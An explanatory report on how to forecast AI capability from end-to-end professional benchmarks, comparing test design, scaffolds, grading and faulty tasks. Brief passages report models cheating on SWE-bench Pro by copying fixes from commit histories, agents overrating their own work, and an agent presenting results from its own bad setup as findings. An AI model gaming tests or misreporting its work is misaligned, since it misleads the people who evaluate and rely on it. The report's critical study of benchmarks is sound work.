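# Forecasting AI capability from current performance on complex end-to-end tasks

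## What a failed project can tell you

Forecasting AI capability means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and how reliably. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. Most benchmarks test one skill at a time. Researchers now also give AI systems whole professional jobs, such as an animated advertisement or a set of architectural drawings, and compare the results with what a professional delivered. The systems still fail most of the hardest jobs, but their scores have risen quickly. People have drawn opposite conclusions from these results.

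One of these jobs is a small architecture commission. The client supplies twelve input files, which contain a scanned cadastral plan (a land registry's drawing of a property), site photographs and measurements. The client wants a clean floor plan with dimensions, some options for the furniture layout, and photorealistic renders (images computed from a 3D model) of the redesigned bathroom. The commission is part of the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test of AI agents on 240 freelance projects, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). The Center for AI Safety, an American group that warns of risks from AI, and the data company Scale AI built the test.

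In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compared the professional's version of the floor plan with attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The newer models drew more accurate plans and built more detailed 3D models than their predecessors, and Fable 5 did best. GPT-5.5's attractive bathroom picture came from an image generator, not from its 3D model. Even so, the Center judged that no client would have accepted Fable 5's files as finished work.

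The floor plan is an end-to-end task, meaning that the system does the whole job, from the client's brief to the finished product, without human help. The files it hands over at the end are the deliverable. The system is an agent, an AI model that works in a loop. It takes an action with a tool, such as a browser, a command line or a graphics program, receives the result, and chooses the next action. The software that gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and budget is called a scaffold. For the July attempts, the Center used Claude Code and Codex CLI, scaffolds that programmers already work with, and added a tool for clicking and typing in graphical programs. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. This kind of setup work is called elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through tools, time, budget and prompting.

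### One score, three questions

People ask three different questions about how good AI is at this sort of work, and each needs different evidence. A rejected floor plan therefore settles less than it seems to.

Observed performance is what a system did in a particular setup on a particular attempt. A rejection is direct evidence of it if the graders judged well. On the RLI, three people compare the agent's files with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. One rejection may be bad luck, because an agent can draw a sound plan on one run and save a corrupt file on the next. Concluding that the system fails at this floor plan therefore requires repeat runs, and concluding that it fails at floor plans in general requires testing it on others as well.

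Capability is what a model could do with better tools, more time or a larger budget. One accepted floor plan proves that the model can do the job in at least one setup, but a rejected plan doesn't show whether it could succeed in another. Testing this requires running the same model again with a different scaffold or budget. Mazeika and colleagues did this with GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model. It completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated programs on a screen. The command-line scaffold doubled the score, but the difference was only about two of the 240 projects.

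The agents' resources have changed since then. The first agents could spend at most $30 on a project, according to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, with up to 24 hours of running time and a powerful graphics processor where the project needed one. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, the Center had also added a second agent that inspects each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The Center reports that this improves results but doesn't say by how much. The July scores therefore reflect both newer models and a stronger setup, and separating the two effects would require running an old model in the new setup or a new model in the old one.

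Forecasting what later models will do requires more than rerunning present ones. It requires scores from successive models on the same test, and some idea of why present models fail and whether the cause is going away. Some of this evidence existed from the start. Besides the pass-or-fail verdict, Mazeika and colleagues had people compare two agents' deliverables and say which came closer to an acceptable one. They used these choices to compute Elo scores, a rating method also used in chess. Newer models generally ranked above older ones, at a time when every agent was completing less than 3% of the projects.

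The verdict on the floor plan may now be out of date. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5, Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A day later it led the RLI leaderboard with 41.3%, compared with Fable 5's 15.8% in July, according to the Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). The total score doesn't show which projects succeeded, so someone would have to look at Fable 5.2's floor plan to know whether it now succeeds.

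### Two opposite errors

When the RLI first appeared, in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Several writers reported the failure rate instead. *Beyond the Hype*, an article from the United Nations University, called it a "Ninety-seven and a half percent failure rate" and recommended citing it to anyone who claims that AI will replace all remote workers within five years. On AI replacing people at work, Semafor's *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) said that the technology "couldn't if it tried". Even Scale AI, which co-developed the RLI, cited "the 97.5% failure rate" in *The Remote Labor Index* as a reason to think that fears of imminent, widespread automation had no support in the data.

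These claims differ in scope. Scale AI wrote that AI was "not yet" able to do complex professional work alone, and it called the 2.5% a starting point for tracking progress. That was a fair description of October 2025. The five-year argument also assumes that agents will improve little in five years, which a single measurement cannot show. UNU itself said that the gap was closing. Semafor also reported a contrary view from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who told Jones that using AIs alone would eventually be more efficient.

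Still, there was good reason to think the early failures were more than minor, temporary problems. Most were far from acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed the graders' written justifications and found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing or malformed parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, with some deliverables in more than one group. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. Many failures occurred because the agents could not check and repair their own work, especially when checking meant inspecting something visual or interactive, as in architecture and game development. The agents came from five companies, and all of them did badly. If rapid progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning had not taught agents to check and repair their work by late 2025, one could reasonably doubt that more progress of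 the same kind would.

That argument, though, holds only as long as the cause it relies on does. The record score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in little more than a year, and some descriptions are out of date. In mid-November 2026, *Remote Labor Index*, a reference page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still listed current scores in the low single digits.

The opposite error is to take the steep rise as proof that AI is about to take over the job. The Center for AI Safety has come close to making this error. In its July 2026 newsletter, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the Center treated the RLI scores as an exponential trend. According to Welingelichte Kringen, it wrote in November that the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon be able to do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people.

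Several points support this reading. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is about four doublings in just over twelve months. The test's developers keep 230 of the 240 projects private, so a company cannot easily train its models on them, and people grade the work. The usual reassurance that workers will move on to whatever the machine cannot do may also not hold. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the electronic calculator replaced human calculators but could not do their next jobs, because it had no general skills. An AI that could do all present remote work probably would have such skills, and could learn the new jobs too.

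But that argument starts from an AI that can do all present remote work, and the best agent still falls short on 58.7% of one sample of it. At the reported pace of doubling, the score would reach 100% within four months of the November result, so the pace must slow soon whatever happens to the models. The remaining projects also may not resemble those that agents already complete. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the hardest ones have many files that must agree with one another, such as a construction drawing, or a 3D model of a house that has to be right from every side. The floor-plan commission fits that description. The RLI also leaves out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, so completing 41% of its projects does not mean that an agent can do 41% of remote work.

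It is also hard to predict from AI's performance on individual tasks whether it can do a whole job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho gives an example from his group's podcast, for which the staff prepare questions for each guest in advance. If an AI wrote better questions than they do, the scarce skill would become following the answers and asking a good follow-up on the spot. The bottleneck, the step that limits the value of the rest of the work, would have moved, and the staff would still have a job. Ho thinks bottlenecks can move surprisingly far before the last one is removed.

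There is early evidence from the freelance market too. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found a shift in demand, new combinations of skills, and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Both companies have a commercial interest in these findings. The study came out on 10 November 2026, one day after the release of Fable 5.2, so it cannot measure that model's effect on demand.

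### Why researchers test whole projects

A high benchmark score has failed to lead to automation before. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, built with the help of hundreds of experts, covers realistic tasks from a wide range of occupations. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 already matched industry experts on it, while the economic effects of AI remained "muted". If AI could do tasks from so many occupations, one would have expected larger effects.

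Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons for the gap between benchmark scores and economic effects. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty to distinguish new models from old ones, without reference to what a human worker achieves. They often choose tasks that are easy to grade. And companies sometimes train their models for the test. A fourth reason is that firms adopt new tools slowly. Small economic effects are therefore weaker evidence against the benchmarks than they may seem, since they could persist for a while even if the scores were an accurate guide to ability.

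The better argument for testing whole projects is that a client cannot use a job that is only mostly done. Ho asked agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to his group's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, successfully copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes. Atlas would have passed a test of copying text, but Ho could not have published the result. Similarly, an accurate floor plan is of little use to the client if the renders show a bathroom of a different shape.

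Hong and colleagues later tested newer models on regular tasks at Epoch AI, including graphic design, and scored the work against a list of criteria. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. On the RLI, which counts a project as completed only if the whole is acceptable, the same models completed 17.9% and 20.8% of projects. The tasks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap in this direction would be expected if agents get most parts of a job right and still fail to produce an acceptable whole. The drawback of all-or-nothing grading is that it does not show what went wrong, since an agent that misread one measurement gets the same result as one that delivered an empty folder.

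After watching agents fail to complete his article, Ho estimated about a 10% chance that an agent would manage the whole publishing task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around mid-2028. He also knew that the length of the computer-use tasks agents could handle was doubling roughly twice a year.

Getting from a failure to figures like these takes several steps. The forecaster chooses a test, reads its score, and checks the setup and the graders, because either can distort the result. The forecaster then looks for the cause of the failure by dividing the project into stages and finding the one that spoils the rest. Knowing how long the job takes a professional may also help. It then becomes worthwhile to extrapolate the trend, work out what the scores mean in economic terms, and write down a forecast with a date and a probability, so that someone can score it later.

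## Choosing a test and reading its score

The choice of test can change a forecast more than the choice of model. Epoch AI's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) compared three tests of professional work. The top scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the RLI. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 held the record on both APEX-Agents and the RLI, so the sevenfold gap between those two scores came from the tests and how their developers ran them.

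### How the three tests are built

The RLI consists mostly of jobs that a client once paid for. Mazeika and colleagues advertised on Upwork and paid freelancers an average of $41 for a piece of past work. Most of the 240 projects came from there, and about 40 came from a wider search that included commissioned work and work found online. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The professionals also reported their hours and their price. The mean is 28.9 hours, but the median is only 11.5, or about a day and a half of work, because some very long projects, a few of them over 100 hours, pull the mean up.

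The developers left out whatever they could not turn into a fixed, repeatable test. Besides teamwork and contact with clients, this ruled out physical work, jobs such as search-engine optimisation whose results take time to judge, and anything graders could not open in a web browser. They also excluded most legal work for privacy reasons. They left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have added little information. Leaving out writing lowers the score. The remaining projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

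The graders judge as a reasonable client would, and they forgive a small flaw in the agent's deliverable if the professional's has a similar one. The developers first tried rubrics, or lists of separate criteria, but found that a design could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards. The main score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the agent's deliverable is at least as good as the professional's.

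OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations rather than from a marketplace. The occupations come from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, modelling them on their own work. In one, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and has to turn a price list into a quote that meets certain international standards, which it must look up. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

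For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and rank two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The result is a win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the model's work as good as or better than the professional's. The blinding is imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

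*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes clutter in its test. The recruitment company Mercor had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spend five to ten days on a client project, usually for an invented company. One expert played the customer, while the others sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides. Each project left behind a file system with 166 files on average, and the experts then wrote tasks for an agent to do inside it. One task is to report a company's price-earnings ratio, using the share price from one file and the earnings from another. There are 480 tasks in 33 file systems, and 422 of the tasks require only a written message as the answer. The experts ran leading agents on their draft tasks and revised them to make them harder. Each task has about four criteria on average, and another AI model marks each criterion as met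 or not met. An agent passes a task only if it meets all the criteria.

### Why the scores were so far apart

The features that Brand and Burnham compared can be set beside the scores:

| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |
| Professional's time (mean) | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Usual output | images, video, 3D models, audio | short written answers | documents, spreadsheets, slides |
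| Information supplied | only what the task needs | much more than the task needs | only what the task needs |
| Origin of the tasks | mostly past jobs | written by experts | written by experts |
| Grading | people compare with a professional's work | an AI model applies a rubric | people compare with a professional's work |

No single row explains the order of the scores. If the scores depended only on how long the tasks take humans, APEX-Agents would be the easiest test, but the best agent passed fewer than a third of its tasks. If they depended only on clutter, the RLI would be about as easy as GDPval.

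For the RLI, Brand and Burnham point to the long hours and to AI models' general weakness at work that is not mainly text. Multimedia work takes people so long partly because they have to get many small details right, so the two causes are hard to separate. One public project, a 3D model and five animations for a set of earbuds, took the freelancer 60 hours. Interior renders of an apartment took 22. Longer projects are not always more valuable, though. The average RLI client paid about $600, which may be less than an experienced corporate lawyer charges for two hours.

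The low scores on APEX-Agents are more surprising, since its tasks are short and nearly all of its answers are text. The likely reasons are the irrelevant files, the deliberate search for tasks that agents fail, and the requirement to meet every criterion. Running the same tasks without the irrelevant files would show how much those files lower the scores. Until someone does that, a forecaster should not treat the 30% as a measure of how well agents work among irrelevant files, because part of the difficulty comes from how the experts chose the tasks.

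An expert who invents a task may forget complications that a real client would have brought, so Brand and Burnham consider the RLI's projects more realistic. Invented tasks can also get easier over time. More than half of GDPval's tasks depend on research, and agents may search the web for them. About 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed, such as a request for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025. A newer model can look up what happened, so the score may rise a little without any gain in ability.

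### A test with scripts for graders

Human graders are slow and expensive, so Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to replace them with scripts in *Agents' Last Exam*. The team, led by the University of California, Berkeley, collected projects from more than 250 experts. Many of these projects had taken days or weeks of professional work. The test has 1,490 task instances in 55 fields, and the developers keep about 90% of the instances private. The agent works on a virtual machine with the software that professionals in the field use. A script then compares the agent's files with a reference solution hidden from the agent.

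In most tasks, the deliverable must meet an initial condition before it can receive any credit. If the task is to program a cutting machine, for example, the tool must not collide with the workpiece. A program that causes a collision scores zero, however accurate the rest of it is. If there is no collision, the grading script gives the program partial credit based on its accuracy.

This method limits what the test can contain. The developers give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because nobody could check the result objectively. Reproducing an existing game is suitable, since a script can compare the maps and characters. For design work, requiring objective checks excludes much of the work of deciding what to make. A script could check the dimensions on the floor plan from the previous section, but not whether the client would like the furniture layout.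 Some tasks produce pictures or video, which an AI model checks by answering narrow yes-or-no questions, but these checks don't test whether a client would like the result either.

The 152 public tasks come in three overlapping tiers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the Codex scaffold, fully passed 38.1% of the easiest tier, 22.7% of the middle tier, which covers all 55 fields, and none of the hardest, for 24.0% overall. The same combination scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work. Sun and colleagues report in their abstract that mainstream agents had an average pass rate below 1% on the hardest tier. That figure is less informative than it seems because they describe the tiers partly by what present agents can do, and a set of tasks that most agents fail completely will have a pass rate close to zero. The middle tier is a better guide for forecasting because its developers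 chose it for breadth.

### What 50% would mean

Suppose an agent scored 50% on each of these tests. On the RLI, a reasonable client would accept half of its projects. A second competent professional would probably score much higher, because graders count a deliverable as a success if it is just as good as the original. The automation rate also gives a $200 logo the same weight as a $10,000 project, so the accepted half may not make up half of the total value.

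On GDPval, a score of 50% is close to parity with human professionals. If two equally good professionals competed and a fifth of the comparisons ended in ties, each would win 40% and have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. A model could therefore score 60% without being any better than the experts. A model's work can also be useful even if it loses, because the grader may have preferred the professional's version for its layout. The split between wins and ties matters too. In February, GPT-5.2 Pro had a win-or-tie rate of 74% and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had 71%, but the Pro version won outright in 60% of comparisons and the other in 50%.

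A test graded with a rubric can produce two scores. The rubric pass rate is the share of criteria that a deliverable meets, and the full-pass rate is the share of tasks on which the deliverable meets every criterion. An agent that met three criteria out of four on every task would have a rubric pass rate of 75% and a full-pass rate of zero. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest full-pass rate in the first APEX-Agents results, at 24.0%, and its average rubric pass rate was 39.5%. Someone who wants to hand over the whole task needs the full-pass rate, but the rubric pass rate may matter more to someone who plans to finish the work by hand.

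A full-pass rate of 50% could come from an agent that always passes half of the tasks and never passes the others, or from one that has an even chance of passing each task. To tell such cases apart, Vidgen and colleagues ran each task eight times. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of tasks on an average attempt, 40.0% at least once in eight attempts, and 11.0% on all eight. The 40% figure is relevant if a person can easily recognise the good attempt, but for unsupervised work the 11% is closer to what a client would experience.

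Elo ratings express odds rather than percentages. A difference of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one in a direct comparison. The RLI sets professionals at 1,000 points, and Manus, the best agent at launch, had 509. This implies that Manus would match or beat a professional about 6% of the time, but its measured automation rate was 2.5%. The two figures can differ because the rating is a best fit to all the comparisons at once and need not reproduce any one of them exactly. Elo is therefore a poor way to estimate how many projects an agent completes.

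### The latest scores

The RLI's top score had reached 41.3% by November 2026. On GDPval, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* gives that model a win-or-tie rate of 84.9%, compared with 47.6% for the best model when the test came out. GDPval is approaching saturation, where the best scores are too high to separate systems. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly less than the ordinary version. Forecasters should be careful about reading a trend into differences that small, particularly as two human graders agree only 71% of the time.

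OpenAI's next major announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports Elo ratings instead of a win-or-tie rate. The ratings come from GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In this version, an AI model compares the outputs of different models with each other, not with a professional's work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494, so on the usual Elo scale Sol would win about four in five comparisons between them. These ratings don't show how often an expert would prefer Sol's work to a professional's. Artificial Analysis (2026) later ran GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks and counted 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. This suggests that Astra works more efficiently, but the turn count doesn't show whether its work is better.

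Opus 4.6 scored 30% on APEX-Agents in February. Several generations of models have come out since, so it would be a mistake to treat that score as the present limit.

Full-pass rates and mean scores on Agents' Last Exam are easy to confuse. In its July announcement OpenAI lists 52.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 46.9% for GPT-5.5 and 40.5% for Anthropic's Fable 5, without stating which kind of score these are. Sun and colleagues had reported full-pass rates of 24.0% for GPT-5.5 and 22.0% for Fable 5. Their mean scores, which include partial credit, average about 42% and 40% over the three tiers, so OpenAI's figures are probably mean scores too. A reader who compared the 52.7% with the paper's 24.0% would conclude that the share of completed tasks had more than doubled within weeks, but most of the apparent jump may come from the change of measure.

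In the same announcement, which model ranks higher depends on the test. Sol is well ahead of Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, but Fable 5 is slightly ahead on GDPval-AA.

### How much real work the tests cover

A forecaster also has to know whether the test includes the kind of work being forecast. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to O\*NET, the American government's catalogue of occupations and work activities. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American employment. Architecture and engineering make up 0.7% of the tasks, although 71% of the work in that field is digital. Management makes up 1.4% of the tasks and law 0.3%. Rapid progress on most agent benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about how well AI can do an architect's work.

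GDPval covered 47.8% of the areas of work in the catalogue, and no other benchmark covered more. The RLI covered 21.7%, but Wang and colleagues could use only nine of its public projects, so that figure is weak evidence of how much the full set of 240 covers. This measure of coverage is also generous, because a single task is enough to count an area as covered.

The result depends heavily on how one divides work into fields. Sun and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into their own 55 fields and found that GDPval covered 16 and the RLI 14. Agents' Last Exam covered all 55, as expected, because they had built it to fill those fields. Mazeika and colleagues reject O\*NET for freelance work because some of its activities, such as "Read materials to determine needed actions", are so general that covering them shows almost nothing. They prefer Upwork's categories. Their objection is a good one for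 the floor plan, which is a single commission with a definite end, but someone forecasting the future of architects as an occupation would still need a catalogue of what architects do all year.

### What all these tests leave out

In each of the four tests, the agent receives its instructions once, works alone and hands in the result. The RLI's original prompt included the sentence "Do not ask any questions." None of the tests measures how well an agent revises its work after feedback. For example, a real client who saw the first version of a floor plan might ask for a larger shower, and the designer would then have to change the plan, the 3D model and the renders while keeping them consistent.

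Giving an agent a complete brief but no chance to talk with the client could bias the scores in either direction. A complete brief makes the job easier, because finding out what the client wants is often part of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when they received less context. But talking with the client can also help. An agent whose first plan has one wrong measurement fails the project on the RLI, whereas a client might point out the mistake and accept a corrected version. The tests don't measure either effect.

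The work that these tests leave out is a large share of many jobs. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent on average 47% of their time on core professional activities, 14% on meetings and another 14% on other communication. Some of the core work also involved contact with customers. The tests also leave out the company policies, habits and plans that an employee has to keep in mind, though APEX-Agents imitates some of this context with emails and old files. This omission matters less for freelance projects, since a freelancer usually doesn't know much about the client's company either. Brand and Burnham conclude that if AI systems scored well on such tests, professionals would spend more time delegating and checking work but would not be replaced outright.

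Some newer tests try to include change over time. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives an agent connected assignments, so that experience from one can help with the next. It also describes ClawMark, a test of work that lasts several days, with online services that change between turns. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has agents run a business, and criticises GDPval and similar tests for ending as soon as the agent reaches its goal. It argues that they cannot show whether an agent recovers from unexpected failures or learns from what it did earlier. These criticisms are reasonable for tests of employment but weaker for tests of single commissions, where the work does end with the deliverable.

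### Questions to ask of a test

Someone forecasting whether agents will be able to handle small architecture commissions by the end of 2027 needs to know how much of a test consists of such work. The RLI includes some, but architecture is one of 23 categories, so the total score could double while agents still failed at floor plans. A score for the architecture category would be more useful, if the developers would supply it. An architect could also build a small private test from old commissions, which already have a brief, input files and an accepted deliverable.

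How to interpret a score depends on how the developers chose the tasks and how many they included. If they removed tasks AI could already do or looked for ones it could not, the score understates how much of the ordinary work agents can manage. If they kept only tasks a script can check, success may not extend to work that is judged on taste. Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0% on APEX-Agents, and even with 480 tasks and eight attempts at each, the 95% confidence interval ran from 20.7% to 27.3%. In a category with ten projects, a single project could change the score by ten percentage points.

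Interpreting a score requires knowing what the test counts as a success and what a competent professional would score by the same standard. The forecast needs to use the same measure as the test. A prediction that clients will accept most floor plans needs something like an automation rate, and a high Elo rating isn't a substitute. It also helps to check whether the score still has room to change. If every agent scores close to zero, real improvement may not show up for some time, and if scores are near saturation, it no longer can.

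Finally, if the client in the forecast can ask for changes, none of these tests measures the event directly, and the forecaster has to estimate separately how often an agent could turn a rejected first version into an acceptable second one.

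## Checking the setup and the graders

A well-chosen test can still produce a misleading score if the agent lacked the tools for the job or the graders judged its work badly. These problems are easy to overlook. Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a small experiment on other AI models. Astra set the models' token budget, which limits how much text they can produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Taking an early RLI score at face value may be the same mistake.

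### How the RLI's setup changed

Brand and Burnham suspect that the first RLI runs understated what the models could do. Agents had one hour per project, and their machines had little of the relevant software. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so the agents used weaker substitutes. The command-line scaffold pushed models to make videos with Google's Veo 3, which is bad at rendering text, so an agent could plan a good advertisement and still fail because Veo misspelled the company's name.

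A higher spending limit alone would probably have changed little for the first agents. Mazeika and colleagues put the average cost of a deliverable at $2.34, and every agent stopped before it reached the $30 limit.

The budget matters more in the July 2026 setup because the agent has the time and tools to keep working. It has 24 hours instead of one, so it can wait for a slow render, look at the result and try again. A powerful graphics processor shortens each render, which leaves time for more attempts. The desktop includes Blender for 3D work, FreeCAD for technical drawings and Kdenlive for video, so the agent can edit a scene directly. The critic agent then uses the remaining budget for revisions. It should be best at catching empty files and truncated videos, which were common early failures and are obvious to anyone who opens the file.

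We don't know how much each change contributed. Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more software, and it completed nine of the 240 projects (3.75%) on the Scale Labs leaderboard. Sonnet 4.5 completed five in the older setup. Unless Opus 4.5 was the weaker model, the extra time and software account for at most the four additional projects. The large increase came in July, when the Center for AI Safety reported on newer models in a setup that also included the critic.

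The effects also may not add up. A model that cannot operate Blender gains nothing from having it installed, while a later model may gain a lot. Rerunning Opus 4.5 in the July setup would be worth doing, because it would show how much of the RLI's rise came from better models. The rerun would cost at most $12,000, at $50 a project. If each evaluation took 11.4 minutes, the average in the first round, three graders would need about 137 hours in total.

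### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 gives a cleaner measurement, because its developer ran the same model in two scaffolds. The developer is ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general reasoning. The test consists of puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the day OpenAI launched the model, reported a score of 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in the other.

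The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The higher-scoring harness cost less to run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as much output. OpenAI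 has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support the finding.

With both models at their highest reasoning setting, the scores were:

| | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history condensed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (semi-private games) | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Replacing Sol with Astra adds 49 points in the first column and 60 in the second. Changing the scaffold adds 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. The two rows use different games, so these differences are rough, but the setup clearly accounts for a large part of the gap between the lowest and highest scores.

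Mixing the columns produces a false trend. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. This comparison makes the new model's gain look like 92 points, when the gain in the Standard harness was 55.

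ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that a test should match the product people use. OpenAI has the better argument for forecasting what clients will get from agents, since clients will use the product with its memory intact. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing companies, although it may handicap a model whose training relied on a feature that the harness removes.

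Scaffolds sometimes matter less than this. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The choice of model explained 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of scaffold 0.36%, partly because some models were very weak. Among the five best models, the shares were 65.6% and 16.5%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored from 53.2% to 64.7% depending on the scaffold.

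The difference probably arose because all five scaffolds in ShellBench were working products and the median run took less than three minutes, while the Standard harness removed something that a long game requires. A bad setup should matter most when it lacks something the task needs, and a design project with hours of rendering and revision needs more from its setup than a restaurant booking does.

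### When the task is faulty

Sometimes even a perfect agent would fail, because the task is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source software projects, in which the agent has to fix a reported problem without seeing the tests that will check its code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. One test required a function name that did not appear in the task description, so a correct fix could fail for using another name. In another task, the tests covered three bugs but the description mentioned only one.

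The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so the highest honest score would be about 84% if nobody could pass them honestly. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but that small gain could reflect how close scores were to the limit rather than slowing progress. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

Models can also score too high because their training data contained the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, its reasoning showed that it had learned a required parameter in training, from the software's later release notes.

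OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a group of engineers found 249. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

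The best model nevertheless passed 80.3%, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. This is possible because some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. Models may also cheat. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. A forecaster therefore cannot correct the score by adding the broken tasks to it.

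The RLI is less vulnerable to impossible tasks because a professional completed every project. Where the professional delivered extras that the brief does not request, graders receive a note to ignore them. A project can still be impossible for the agent, however, because the professional used their own software, such as Photoshop, which the agent's desktop may not have.

### How reliable the human graders are

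Mazeika and colleagues report that the RLI's graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this doesn't show that they agreed on which deliverables deserved to pass. When almost every deliverable fails, graders will often agree by chance. Two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of the deliverables would agree on 95% of them, because both would nearly always say no.

The audits are better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues checked every deliverable that the graders had accepted, so the 2.5% is unlikely to include many false successes. Two of the authors also graded work from 50 random projects themselves and found no wrong rejections. A sample of 50 can't rule out rare errors, though. Wrong rejections could have been as frequent as 5.8%, which would put the true automation rate at about 8%, more than three times the measured 2.5%, although nothing suggests that they were that frequent.

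Graders were told to stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. This works when the flaw is obvious, such as an empty folder, but a floor plan with one wrong wall length may look fine until someone measures it, and 11 minutes is not long for checking a set of drawings. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement between graders to fall as the agents' work improved, and suggested more experienced graders and longer evaluations. Brand and Burnham also wanted to know what the developers do to make graders think like a paying client instead of judging by appearances.

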